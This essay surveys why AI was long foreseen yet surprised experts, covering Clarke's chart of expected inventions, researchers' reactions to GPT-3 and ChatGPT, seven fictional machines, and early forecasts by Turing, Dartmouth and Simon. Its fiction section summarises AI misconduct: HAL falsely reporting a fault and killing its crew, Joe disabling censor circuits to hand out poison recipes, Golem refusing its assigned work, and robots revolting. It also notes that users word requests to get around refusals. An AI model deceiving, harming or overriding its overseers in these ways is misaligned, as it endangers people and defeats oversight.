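# Why artificial intelligence was foreseen for decades and still arrived unexpectedly

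## What it means to foresee a technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that require thought in people, such as holding a conversation, translating a letter or playing chess. Novelists wrote about thinking machines before anyone had built an electronic computer, and by the 1950s researchers were predicting when they would be built. But when programs that could converse, translate and write competently appeared around 2020, they astonished many of the people who had spent their careers trying to build them.

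Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the study of how to make computers handle human language. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3, a text-generating program OpenAI released in 2020, and tried it on the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on. He estimated that he could now reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and he describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, gave GPT-3 logic questions to expose it as a party trick, then had to tell his group that it was much more than that. Callison-Burch says of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022, "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did." *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024)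 also describes an existential crisis among many researchers in the field.

Nor did the surprises stop there. Knuth (2026), in *Claude’s Cycles*, begins with the words "Shock! Shock!" Donald Knuth, one of the best-known computer scientists alive, had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. (A friend of his had posed the question and coached the program, which took about an hour to find a construction for odd numbers. Knuth supplied the proof.)

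All of these people knew the idea of a thinking machine, and several were paid to work on one, so whatever surprised them was more specific than the idea itself.

### Clarke's chart

The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made an early attempt to separate what people had foreseen from what they had not in *Profiles of the Future*, a book of essays first published in 1962. His list of "The Unexpected" contained achievements and discoveries that, as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen much in advance: X-rays, nuclear energy, photography, sound recording, transistors, lasers and carbon dating. His list of "The Expected" contained ideas that had been around for hundreds or thousands of years, whether or not anyone had realised them. It included automobiles, submarines and spaceships, as well as immortality, teleportation and communication with the dead.

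Robots are also on the list, at least as *Welcome to the Future*, a survey of old predictions, reproduces it from the 1963 edition. A 1975 almanac, quoted in Gizmodo's *In 1975, Arthur C. Clarke Predicted Flying Cars and Smarter Pets*, lists them in the same place, just before death rays. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, transcribes the chart from a paperback of the 1999 edition without robots, so either the later edition dropped the word or Arsov did. Every version includes "artificial life".

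Clarke used X-rays as his model of the unexpected. He argued that before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, no one had even imagined seeing into a living body through the skin. To illustrate the difference between expected and unexpected inventions, he imagined showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. All four would soon understand how a diesel engine, a steam turbine or a helicopter worked, but they would have no mental framework for a nuclear reactor, a radar set or an electronic computer.

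In *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, a post on the technology blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly writes that he knows of no data behind Clarke's chart. Clarke did not search old books for the first mention of each invention. Kelly thinks Clarke asked whether the invention would perplex a brilliant person from the past. He also thinks an invention counts as expected when it has a good analogy to something people can already picture.

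On that reading, AI is oddly split between the expected and the unexpected. The robot is expected, since anyone can picture an artificial servant. The electronic computer, however, is among the devices that would have baffled Archimedes, and Clarke lists electronics and transistors as unexpected. People had long expected the behaviour but had no idea what mechanism would produce it. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* finds the same gap in a series of speculative books from the 1920s, where some of the more visionary authors came very close to the idea of the computer but never quite saw it clearly.

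In a later Technium post, *The Unpredicted vs the Over-Expected*, Kelly goes further and calls AI "Over-Expected". He writes that no other technology was so widely anticipated before it came, and that people imagined its social consequences for a century, nearly always as disasters. He contrasts this with the internet. Science fiction had picture phones, tablets and encyclopaedias on a screen, but in his account it had no web of linked documents that anyone could post to. The nearest thing he can find is a 1945 memo by the American scientist Vannevar Bush.

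Others would dispute this. Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact* credits futurologists of the 1920s and 1930s with foreseeing wireless internet, and Times Higher Education's *Space-age Odysseus* credits Clarke's novel *2001* with anticipating the "wiring" of the planet. Kelly himself, in the earlier post, had treated the World Wide Web as the universal library that people had sought for ages. I think the disagreement is more about how to describe the internet than about the historical record. Many people foresaw a universal library, but hardly anyone foresaw a place where strangers publish to one another without an editor. Whether AI was foreseen likewise depends on what the term is taken to cover.

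### Possibility, method, date and form

A person can foresee that a technology is possible, how it will be achieved, when it will arrive, or what form it will take in daily life. Clarke claimed to foresee only what was possible. "My only concern is with what, not with when", he wrote in the introduction to his book, and elsewhere he said that two developments were both going to happen, "but nobody knows when".

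Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865) shows how far apart the four can lie. Verne had people travel to the Moon, and people did. He even put the launch in Florida, close to the real site, as *Welcome to the Future* notes. But his travellers leave from the barrel of a cannon, which would have killed them. They go shortly after the American Civil War, about a century early. And a private club of gun enthusiasts organises the trip, where the real one was a programme of the United States government. (Verne was writing an adventure and may not have meant any of it as a forecast, so "wrong" is a little unfair to him.)

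Someone who is mistaken about how a goal will be reached cannot know which parts are still missing, and so has little basis for predicting when it will be reached. Even knowing the right principle may not be enough. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of automatic computing in the early nineteenth century, but Clarke's chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), explains that the precision engineering for his cogs and gears did not exist. Even with such engineering, the machine would have been slow. Fast computing required electronics, and nobody in Babbage's day could have predicted that these would arrive in the 1940s.

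Another reason the form of a technology is hard to foresee is that it includes side effects. According to Kelly, Clarke used to say that anyone could imagine a horseless carriage and that the difficult part was imagining the vast car parks. AI has also had side effects that were hard to imagine. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a student handed Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, a paper that the chatbot had written and that had Fellbaum's name on it. When the student asked her some questions about it, she leafed through it and took it for her own.

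### Some technical terms

These programs are neural networks, which are made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The strengths are set through training rather than by hand. Software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted answer, and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error. It then moves on to the next example, repeating the process millions or billions of times.

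Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Running a trained network also takes compute, but producing a single answer takes far less than training did.

A language model is a program, nowadays a neural network, that trains on text by predicting the next piece of it. Given the words "the capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the text. Because the right answer is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and developers can use about as much text as they can collect. Large models also gain other abilities from this training, such as translating and answering questions.

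A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems and compare them with each other, and often with people. Once the best systems solve nearly all the problems, the benchmark is "saturated", and researchers can no longer use it to tell which of those systems is better.

### Ways for an arrival to be unexpected

A technology can arrive later than people forecast. When Clarke was working on the script of *2001* in the mid-1960s, even 1992 seemed a reasonable date for HAL, the film's talking computer. He wrote in a postscript, which Arsov reproduces, that such a machine proved far more difficult than any AI enthusiast had imagined. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s and, he believed, again when he was writing, but that they were probably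 underestimating it in the long run.

A technology can also arrive earlier than experts expect. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language program built on the transformer, a neural network design that the company's researchers had published the year before. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalls that people around him assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. GPT-3 came out two years later. It was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and was built without any of the breakthroughs Bowman's colleagues had been waiting for. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, found that the commonsense knowledge she could get out of GPT-2 was "near zero", while about two-thirds of what she got out of GPT-3 was good.

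Technical goals can come within reach in an unexpected order. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL reads lips, which Arthur C. Clarke thought somewhat improbable even for a machine that clever. By the 1999 edition of his book, researchers were working intensively on lip-reading, while the rest of HAL's abilities were still far off.

A technology can also arrive by a route that nobody foresaw. Clarke's example is the atomic bomb. He wrote that until about 1940, people who believed nuclear energy could be released almost certainly pictured elaborate electrical "atom smashers", and hardly anyone would have accepted that bringing two lumps of metal together would do it. Language researchers had a similar experience with the transformer. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembers one of its inventors presenting it to academics and stressing, almost as a provocation, how little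 the design owed to any insight about language. The audience mainly concluded that it was "all just hacks". Ray Mooney, who directs the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, but he says he had not realised that such a model could do amazing things when trained on a lot of data.

One arrival can be unexpected in several of these ways at once. Machines that could converse came later than people forecast in the 1960s, sooner than they assumed in 2018, and by a route that many specialists had looked at and dismissed. Not everyone was surprised. Mooney's own student Nazneen Rajani read the transformer paper in his reading group and thought it looked like a turning point. Bowman, who checked results that other researchers submitted to a benchmark, noticed that more and more of the gains came from old or simple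 ideas at larger scale, and concluded that powerful general systems were on the way. But in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, a survey of the field included the claim that scaling solves practically any important problem, and Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, thought that people who believed such things sounded like "nutcases".

### What different kinds of evidence can show

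Fiction can show that an idea was in circulation by a certain year and how people pictured it, but not that anyone expected it to happen. With thousands of stories about AI, some are bound to match reality by luck. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, from the companion site to a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of H. G. Wells, who wrote about a nuclear bomb in 1914 but had it burn for days rather than explode all at once. In 1939, President Roosevelt would have been wrong to dismiss the prospect of a real bomb because a novelist had thought of it first, and equally wrong to plan around the novel. This seems right even if one rejects the book's larger argument.

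Researchers' dated statements are better material, because a date can turn out wrong, but they are still hard to word precisely. Brooks, who attaches a no-earlier-than date, a by-date or both to each of his predictions, says that defining exactly what he is predicting is almost impossible. People also repeat the brilliant forecasts and the ridiculous ones and forget the rest. Grading a whole body of predictions corrects some of this bias, but the score then depends on how lenient the grader is. *Welcome to the Future* says that forecasters improve their odds by being vague, predicting a great many things, or choosing a date so distant that nobody will remember to check.

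Histories of single goals, such as machine translation or computer chess, can show what was missing at each stage, but each covers only one case, and its historian knows the outcome. Recollections are even weaker evidence. The interviews in Quanta Magazine took place years after the events, and hindsight bias may have changed what people remembered. Clarke had watched critics of space travel go very quickly from "It's impossible" to "I said it could be done all the time."

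Surveys avoid that problem by recording what many experts thought before the outcome was known, but a survey's average depends on who replied and how the question defined its goal. Forecasts whose dates have passed are the cleanest test of foresight, but most of them cover a few years and concern benchmark scores, which are weak evidence about daily life.

Measurements of computing power and data reliably show what went into a system, but not what abilities a given amount would produce. Laboratory studies of how abilities appear as models grow address that question, though only for the abilities somebody thought to test. Theoretical arguments can explain why even a well-informed person might find it hard to predict when a goal will be reached. The other evidence is needed to check whether that explanation fits what happened.

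## What science fiction described and what it missed

People have imagined intelligent machines since at least Homer's *Iliad*, from about 800 BCE, according to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Most of the old stories give too little detail to compare with real machines, but some writers since the nineteenth century have explained what their machines consist of, where they came from and what goes wrong with them. Seven of these works, dating from 1863 to 2013, are well known partly because they remind readers of the present. A match between one of them and a modern chatbot therefore proves little, and it is more useful to look at what nearly all of them left out.

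### Seven machines

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler had no particular device in mind, but he noticed that watches were smaller than the clocks they descended from and that engineers kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves. He thought this power would one day do for machines what intellect does for people. He expected people to eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to be treated kindly because the machines would need human hands to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He called the outcome "simply a question of time" and gave no date. He demanded the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, humanity was already enslaved.

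Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots look like people and are made of an artificial living substance. An island factory makes and sells them as cheap workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. The factory's director says that a robot could repeat a twenty-volume encyclopaedia word for word but would never think of anything new. After one of the company's scientists makes some of them more human, the robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder.

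In stories Isaac Asimov published from 1940 onwards, engineers build three laws into robots' brains. A robot may not harm a person, must obey people unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. In many of the stories, the laws have unintended effects. In "Runaround" (1942), a man on Mercury sends a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. He gives the order casually, so it has little force, and the robot's makers have strengthened its self-protection because it is expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the self-protection balance, and the robot runs in circles.

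Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) came much closer to the present. Its narrator repairs "logics", household machines with a screen and a keyboard. Each logic connects to a "tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts, and the tanks connect to one another across the country. People use logics for video calls, share prices, bookkeeping and advice on their love lives, and children use them to do their homework.

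One logic, Joe, leaves the factory with a flaw too small for any gauge to detect, and it makes him an individual. The narrator says Joe isn't vicious and just wants to work well. Joe makes every logic in town offer to tell people how to do whatever they want, and he disables the "censor circuits" that normally refuse requests on grounds of public policy. A repairman who jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife receives a recipe for an untraceable poison. A boy gets a counterfeiting device, and an engineer gets the answer to a problem his company has worked on for thirty years. When the narrator begs a technician to shut down the tank, the technician replies that the tank has done the computing for every business for years, and that people have forgotten how to run a civilisation without it.

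HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship, talks, plays chess and reads lips. It reports a fault that does not exist and then kills all but one of the crew. In the novel written alongside the film, Arthur C. Clarke attributes this to a conflict between HAL's duty to give accurate information and its orders to hide the voyage's purpose from the two astronauts who were awake.

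The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published the first parts of *Golem XIV* in 1973. Golem is an American military supercomputer. According to the encyclopaedia article *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, it stops helping people win wars because it considers war and violence illogical. It gives lectures on human nature instead.

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man buys an operating system that names itself Samantha and exists only as a voice. Samantha sorts his email, jokes with him, composes music and sends some of his letters to a publisher. The two fall in love. Later he learns that Samantha is holding 8,316 other conversations at that moment and is in love with 641 others.

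### How they compare with a language model in 2026

| Machine | Body | Origin | Strengths | Weaknesses | Owners and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's machines | Ordinary machinery | Engineers improve each generation | Self-regulation, calm | Cannot reproduce without people | People at first, then nobody |
| *R.U.R.* | Human-looking, living tissue | Chemical recipe and factory | Labour, memory | No originality | One company sells to employers and armies |
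| Asimov's robots | Metal, mostly human-shaped | Engineers design the brain and its laws | Physical work | Conflicts between laws | One company supplies industry |
| Leinster's logics | Screen and keys | Factory, plus one accident | Facts, calculation, plans | Poor grasp of what people mean | One company serves every household |
| HAL | Cameras and a voice throughout a ship | Artificial brain grown by a learning program | Speech, chess, running the ship | Conflict between orders | A space mission and its crew |
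| Golem XIV | Very large computer | Military programme | Reasoning | Refuses its job | The US military, then scholars |
| Samantha | Voice only | Programmers, then experience | Conversation, writing, music | Outgrows its user | One company sells to the public |
| Language model, 2026 | Servers in data centres | Training on text, then on feedback and practice tasks | Language, programming, mathematics | Confident errors, limits that users can talk it past | A few companies; hundreds of millions of users |

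The writers were mostly right about who would own the machines. All of them except Butler imagined machines owned by a company or a government, and in *Her* and *A Logic Named Joe* the machines are commercial products used in ordinary homes. Butler has so far been right that machines depend on people to build and power them.

Science fiction was divided on whether artificial intelligence would have a body. Čapek and Asimov imagined artificial people, while Leinster, Clarke, Lem and Jonze imagined AI without limbs. Anyone who chose these examples with a chatbot in mind would favour the second group.

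The largest gap is that none of the seven machines gets its abilities by learning to predict what people have written. Clarke came nearest. In the novel of *2001*, researchers in the 1980s discover how to generate neural networks automatically under a learning program, by a process much like the growth of a human brain. Nobody can ever know the precise details of the result. This fairly describes how developers now make language models, and their trouble understanding them. Clarke may have drawn on expert advice, since Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, was a consultant on the film and Clarke credited the fictional discovery partly to him.

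Clarke did not guess what the network would learn from, and neither did Jonze 45 years later. Samantha attributes her character to the personalities of the programmers who wrote her and to her own experience. Developers trained real models on the writing of millions of people who did not know it would be used that way. That writing contained jokes, condolences and arguments as well as facts, so a program that learns to continue all of it learns many manners at once. Lem imagined a similar result but not its cause. His fictional editor explains that Golem has no personality of its own but can take on any it likes when it deals with people.

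Science fiction writers did not foresee how AI would originate, so they had no reason to get the order in which its abilities arrived right. Asimov's first robot story, "Robbie" (1940), is about a robot nursemaid who plays with a small girl, understands her, and saves her from being run over by a tractor, but cannot speak. In the version Asimov collected in *I, Robot*, the only talking machine the girl meets is a museum exhibit that takes up much of a room. It answers questions that an engineer has approved, and it breaks down when she asks it about other robots. The real order was almost the reverse. In 2026 anyone with a phone can talk to a machine about nearly anything, but no family could safely leave a toddler with a robot.

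Writing and art also came sooner than the stories would suggest. Čapek's director took it for granted that a robot with a perfect memory would have no ideas. Jonze knew better, but the hero of *Her* still earns his living composing personal letters for strangers, in an office full of people who do the same, in a world where Samantha is on sale. A language model can write such letters. (Jonze probably needed the job for his theme, which is people handing over their intimacy to others, so it would be unfair to call this a mistake.)

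The stories also missed the characteristic weakness of language models, which routinely make things up in good prose. Leinster's narrator believes the poison recipe at once, because a logic "can no more make a mistake" than any other computing machine. Later he traces Joe by asking the network where the faulty machine is, since logics cannot lie. HAL claims that no computer of its series has ever made an error, and the crew treat its one wrong report as an emergency. Leinster's narrator also complains that logics are useless for working out what his wife meant by a remark, and only work on "things that make sense". Language models handle tone and implication fairly well, so Leinster had their strengths and weaknesses nearly reversed.

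His censor circuits were a better prediction. Developers train models to refuse some requests, including requests for poisons, and users look for wording that gets around the refusals. But the crisis in the story ends when the narrator unplugs one freak machine and puts it in his cellar. Developers now run many copies of the same trained network at once, and where a company has published the network for anyone to download, nobody can collect all the copies. Of the seven works, only *Her* has one system talking to thousands of people at once.

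Leinster's logics come surprisingly close to home computers on the internet, but they don't contradict Kevin Kelly's claim that science fiction had no web to which anyone could post. Technicians put the facts into the tanks, and the public only retrieves them.

### What surveys of the stories found

Seven works are too few to support much, but larger collections exist. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four pairs of hopes and fears about AI. People hope for a much longer life but fear losing their identity, and they hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will fulfil their desires but fear that humans will stop needing one another, and they hope it will give them power over others but fear it will turn on them. Cave and Dihal argue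 that control connects each hope with its fear.

The scheme fits the seven works easily. *R.U.R.* moves from a life without work to an uprising, and *Her* moves from fulfilled desire to loneliness. The narrator of *A Logic Named Joe* knows exactly how dangerous Joe is, but at the end he thinks about plugging Joe back in to ask how an old man can avoid staying old.

These categories describe feelings about AI, however, and a story can express the right fear about a machine that nobody will ever build. Cave and Dihal warn that such perceptions may be quite detached from the real technology but can still influence how people develop and regulate it.

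The Royal Society's report on AI narratives is based on expert opinion rather than a measurement of the stories themselves. It combines what participants said about the limits of common stories, fictional and otherwise, at four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Beth Singler also criticises the range of stories available. She objects to the dominance of dystopia and says that young, white men write most of the narratives, largely for one another. She believes this directly influences AI researchers.

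Hudson and colleagues made a stronger claim in a 2021 paper, quoted by Jennifer Chubb of the University of York, that stories about AI have "foreshadowed and heralded" the technologies by years and sometimes decades. This is plainly true of individual stories. To test it as a claim about foresight, somebody would have to list all the stories about thinking machines from a given period, decide in advance what counts as a match, and report how many of the machines came to exist. Neither Cave and Dihal's survey nor the Royal Society's workshops were designed to do this. Without such a count, a reader cannot tell whether Leinster had more foresight than other writers or was one of hundreds guessing in different directions.

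Journalists make the problem worse. In the 2002 film *Minority Report*, police in 2054 arrest people for murders they have not yet committed, and technology journalists still regularly ask whether the film predicted the future. Glenhaber and Sridharan (2025) examined this coverage in *Precog visions* and found that reporters often discussed the film's gesture-controlled computers and personalised advertisements but rarely its police jetpacks. Some credited the film with technologies that had nothing to do with it.

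### Fiction as a brief for builders

A story can also match a later machine because somebody used the story to get the machine built. David Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, introduced the term "diegetic prototype" for one way this happens. A diegetic prototype is a technology that does not yet exist but works in the world of a film (its "diegesis"), where characters use it as an everyday object. The audience sees that it works, that it is safe and that people need it, which is more than an inventor can usually show with a half-finished device. Kirby distinguishes it from a "speculative scenario", such as the journey to the centre of the Earth in *The Core* (2003), which film-makers make look plausible although they know nobody can do it.

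Kirby's opening case is *Threshold*, a 1981 film in which a young woman receives a permanent artificial heart and leaves hospital in good health. Surgeons in Utah first performed this operation on a living patient in December 1982. Robert Jarvik, who invented the heart used in Utah, had also designed the one in the film and modelled it on his own, so the dates alone make the film seem more prophetic than it was. Jarvik was one of eleven doctors the film listed as consultants, and he had good reason to want a nervous public to see the operation succeed.

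The gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report* has a similar history. John Underkoffler had just finished a doctorate on interactive technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when the film's designers toured his laboratory and hired him. He treated the film as a research project. He worked out a complete language of gestures, drawing on sign language, police hand signals, air traffic control and a system of hand signs for musical notes, and wrote manuals for it, although little of the language appears on screen. He also suggested a fault in which the hero reaches out to shake someone's hand and the computer follows the movement, sweeping all his data into a corner of the screen. Underkoffler reasoned that audiences distrust perfect machines, and the fault also showed how sensitive the system was. Afterwards, companies asked him whether the technology was real and, if not,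 whether they could pay him to build it. He founded a company, which won a development contract from the defence firm Raytheon.

Kirby draws heavily on what the consultants and film-makers told him, and Underkoffler, who considers the film crucial, cannot know what investors would have done without it. Glenhaber and Sridharan point out that many of the experts who advised on *Minority Report* had no such success. But the research came before the film, and the film before the funding, so the later product's resemblance to the film is almost no evidence of anyone's ability to foresee technology.

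None of Kirby's main cases concerns a thinking machine, but AI developers have also pointed to fiction as a model for their products. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it described Grok as "modeled after the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy", the talkative electronic guidebook in Douglas Adams's comic novels. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a new conversational voice for ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman posted "her". In both cases the company already had a language model, which could talk because of its training. The fiction helped to decide the product's way of talking, or at least to market it.

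Direct influence of this kind may be unusual. For the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in what the researchers chose to study, their choice of career, the bonds within research groups, how they explained their work, how they thought about ethics, and how they pictured the societies their work might lead to.

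Most individual researchers reported modest influences from fiction. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes a networks researcher whose team read William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* when it came out. It made them think about a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. Another researcher went into robotics largely because of Asimov. A third, who works on computing and emotion, said she had learnt about human behaviour from Agatha Christie. One research centre has named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint that she should read them.

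Twenty volunteers recalling their own reading cannot establish how much any book changed the field, and Dillon calls for larger studies. She also found that claims of direct influence are rare and often prove wrong when checked. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, although the standard example of direct influence is that he invented it in a story. One of his stories did inspire Minsky to spend six months with scientists at an American national laboratory trying unsuccessfully to work out a space elevator.

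Famous admirers are limited evidence of science fiction's influence on AI. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon cites Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs often run a utopia, but liking those novels is not enough for an engineer to know what to build. Other literature matters too. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) draws on the papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, and argues that reading literature influenced his life and work.

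### Whether the writers were predicting anything

Many writers would object to being scored on their predictions. Ursula K. Le Guin wrote in a 1976 introduction to her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* that "science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive", meaning that she used invented worlds to describe her own. Butler's letter reads more like satire than a forecast, and Leinster's story is a farce about a man hiding from an old girlfriend. Even Steven Spielberg gathered scientists and futurists to work out a plausible 2054 for *Minority Report*, but one of them recalled that no future was acceptable if it got in the way of the chase scenes.

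In *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal makes the same point about Asimov, calling his laws "a storytelling device". She finds it slightly terrifying that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them. Asimov needed laws that sounded complete but failed in interesting ways, so an engineer who adopts them also adopts their failures.

The stories can still help people think about the future. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) acknowledges that apocalyptic stories may undermine public confidence in useful AI, but defends fiction as a way for people to examine a scenario and decide whether it is plausible. They can then dismiss a baseless fear or consider one that had sounded too far-fetched. In 1946, Leinster's readers could have thought about a machine that answers every question for everyone without believing that one was coming. Some writers did intend their machines at least partly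 as forecasts, as Clarke did with HAL.

The need for a plot may also explain some of what science fiction missed. A novelist needs a character, so the machine tends to be a single individual with a name and a will of its own. Its failures need to be dramatic, with a cause the reader can discover by the end, as with HAL and Asimov's robots. It would be hard to write a story about a program that drafts emails for millions of people and occasionally invents a reference, even for an author who had foreseen it.

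## What AI researchers said about dates

Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no view on how soon human-level AI would come. The famous predictions come from a handful of prominent people. Later writers have repeated them so often that some of the best known have lost their context, and one may never have been made.

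### Turing's fifty years

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the most exact early forecast. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game". A man and a woman sit in a separate room and type answers to an interrogator, who tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often.

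In 1950, Alan Turing wrote in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" that he believed people would be able to program a computer to play the imitation game well in about fifty years. The computer would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, and an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling it from a person after five minutes of questioning. Turing meant this figure as a forecast, not a pass mark. He also thought that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

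Turing based the storage figure on a rough argument about the brain, whose capacity was estimated at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought people used only a small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits. The computer at Manchester held about 165,000 digits, so his machine needed about 6,000 times as much storage, but he thought 10⁷ digits was already practicable. He doubted that computers needed to be any faster.

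The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day, they would write about 1.1 billion digits. To speed this up, he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the ones that learned best. Turing expected that the teacher would mostly not know what was going on inside the machine.

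This is closer to how developers now make AI than anything in the fiction of the time, although Turing pictured lessons, rewards and punishments rather than a vast collection of text. He gave much less support for the date. He told his readers that he had no very convincing arguments for his views, and said he was publishing them because conjectures suggest useful lines of research. His 10⁹ binary digits are about 125 megabytes. Home computers had that much storage well before 2000, but nobody had produced the program he predicted by that year.

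### A summer at Dartmouth

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten people. The study was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these goals in one summer.

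The proposal gives no date for a thinking machine, and progress on one problem out of four was not an absurd target for a summer. Its remark about hardware was overconfident. The proposers granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had.

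Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked whether a careful reader in 1955 could have known that the Dartmouth proposal was too optimistic. They concluded that it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. The proposers were as expert as anyone, and they had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing mathematics that otherwise required highly trained people, so people had little reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

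One warning sign was that the IBM 701, which one of the proposers had helped design, had only 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected such machines to be intelligent had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. This was not obviously false in 1955, but it was a large assumption to leave unstated.

Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong, which seems harsh given how little the proposers promised in it. The criticism fits their private hopes better. John McCarthy, who organised the workshop with Marvin Minsky and two others, said fifty years later that it had not lived up to his expectations because AI was harder than they had thought.

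### Ten years to the chess championship

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had far less to say about what they would do next summer and far more about the next decade. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions in a talk that Simon gave at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Within ten years:

- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
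- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Simon then said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This was the boldest claim in the talk and the only one about human-level AI, but he gave no year for it.

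Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence Simon gave his audience. He warned that successful programs were "still very few". One could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had written with a colleague, found proofs of theorems. A computer in Illinois composed music using, he believed, Palestrina's counterpoint. Another, at a manufacturer, designed small electric motors, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon based his ten-year forecast on these programs and on the speed of research. Each program did one task, and he could not have learned from these examples how much harder the next task would be.

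Simon had critics at once. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to describe machines with words like "think" and "create" without carefully stating what the words meant. Simon and Newell replied that they were using the words in exactly the same sense as for people.

The ten years ended in 1967 without a computer chess champion, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. The psychology prediction also came true late, because psychologists could not easily use computers. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was an obvious place for the new approach to catch on, but in 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969, researchers there had not simulated any thinking. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that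 most psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, and Simon found this convincing.

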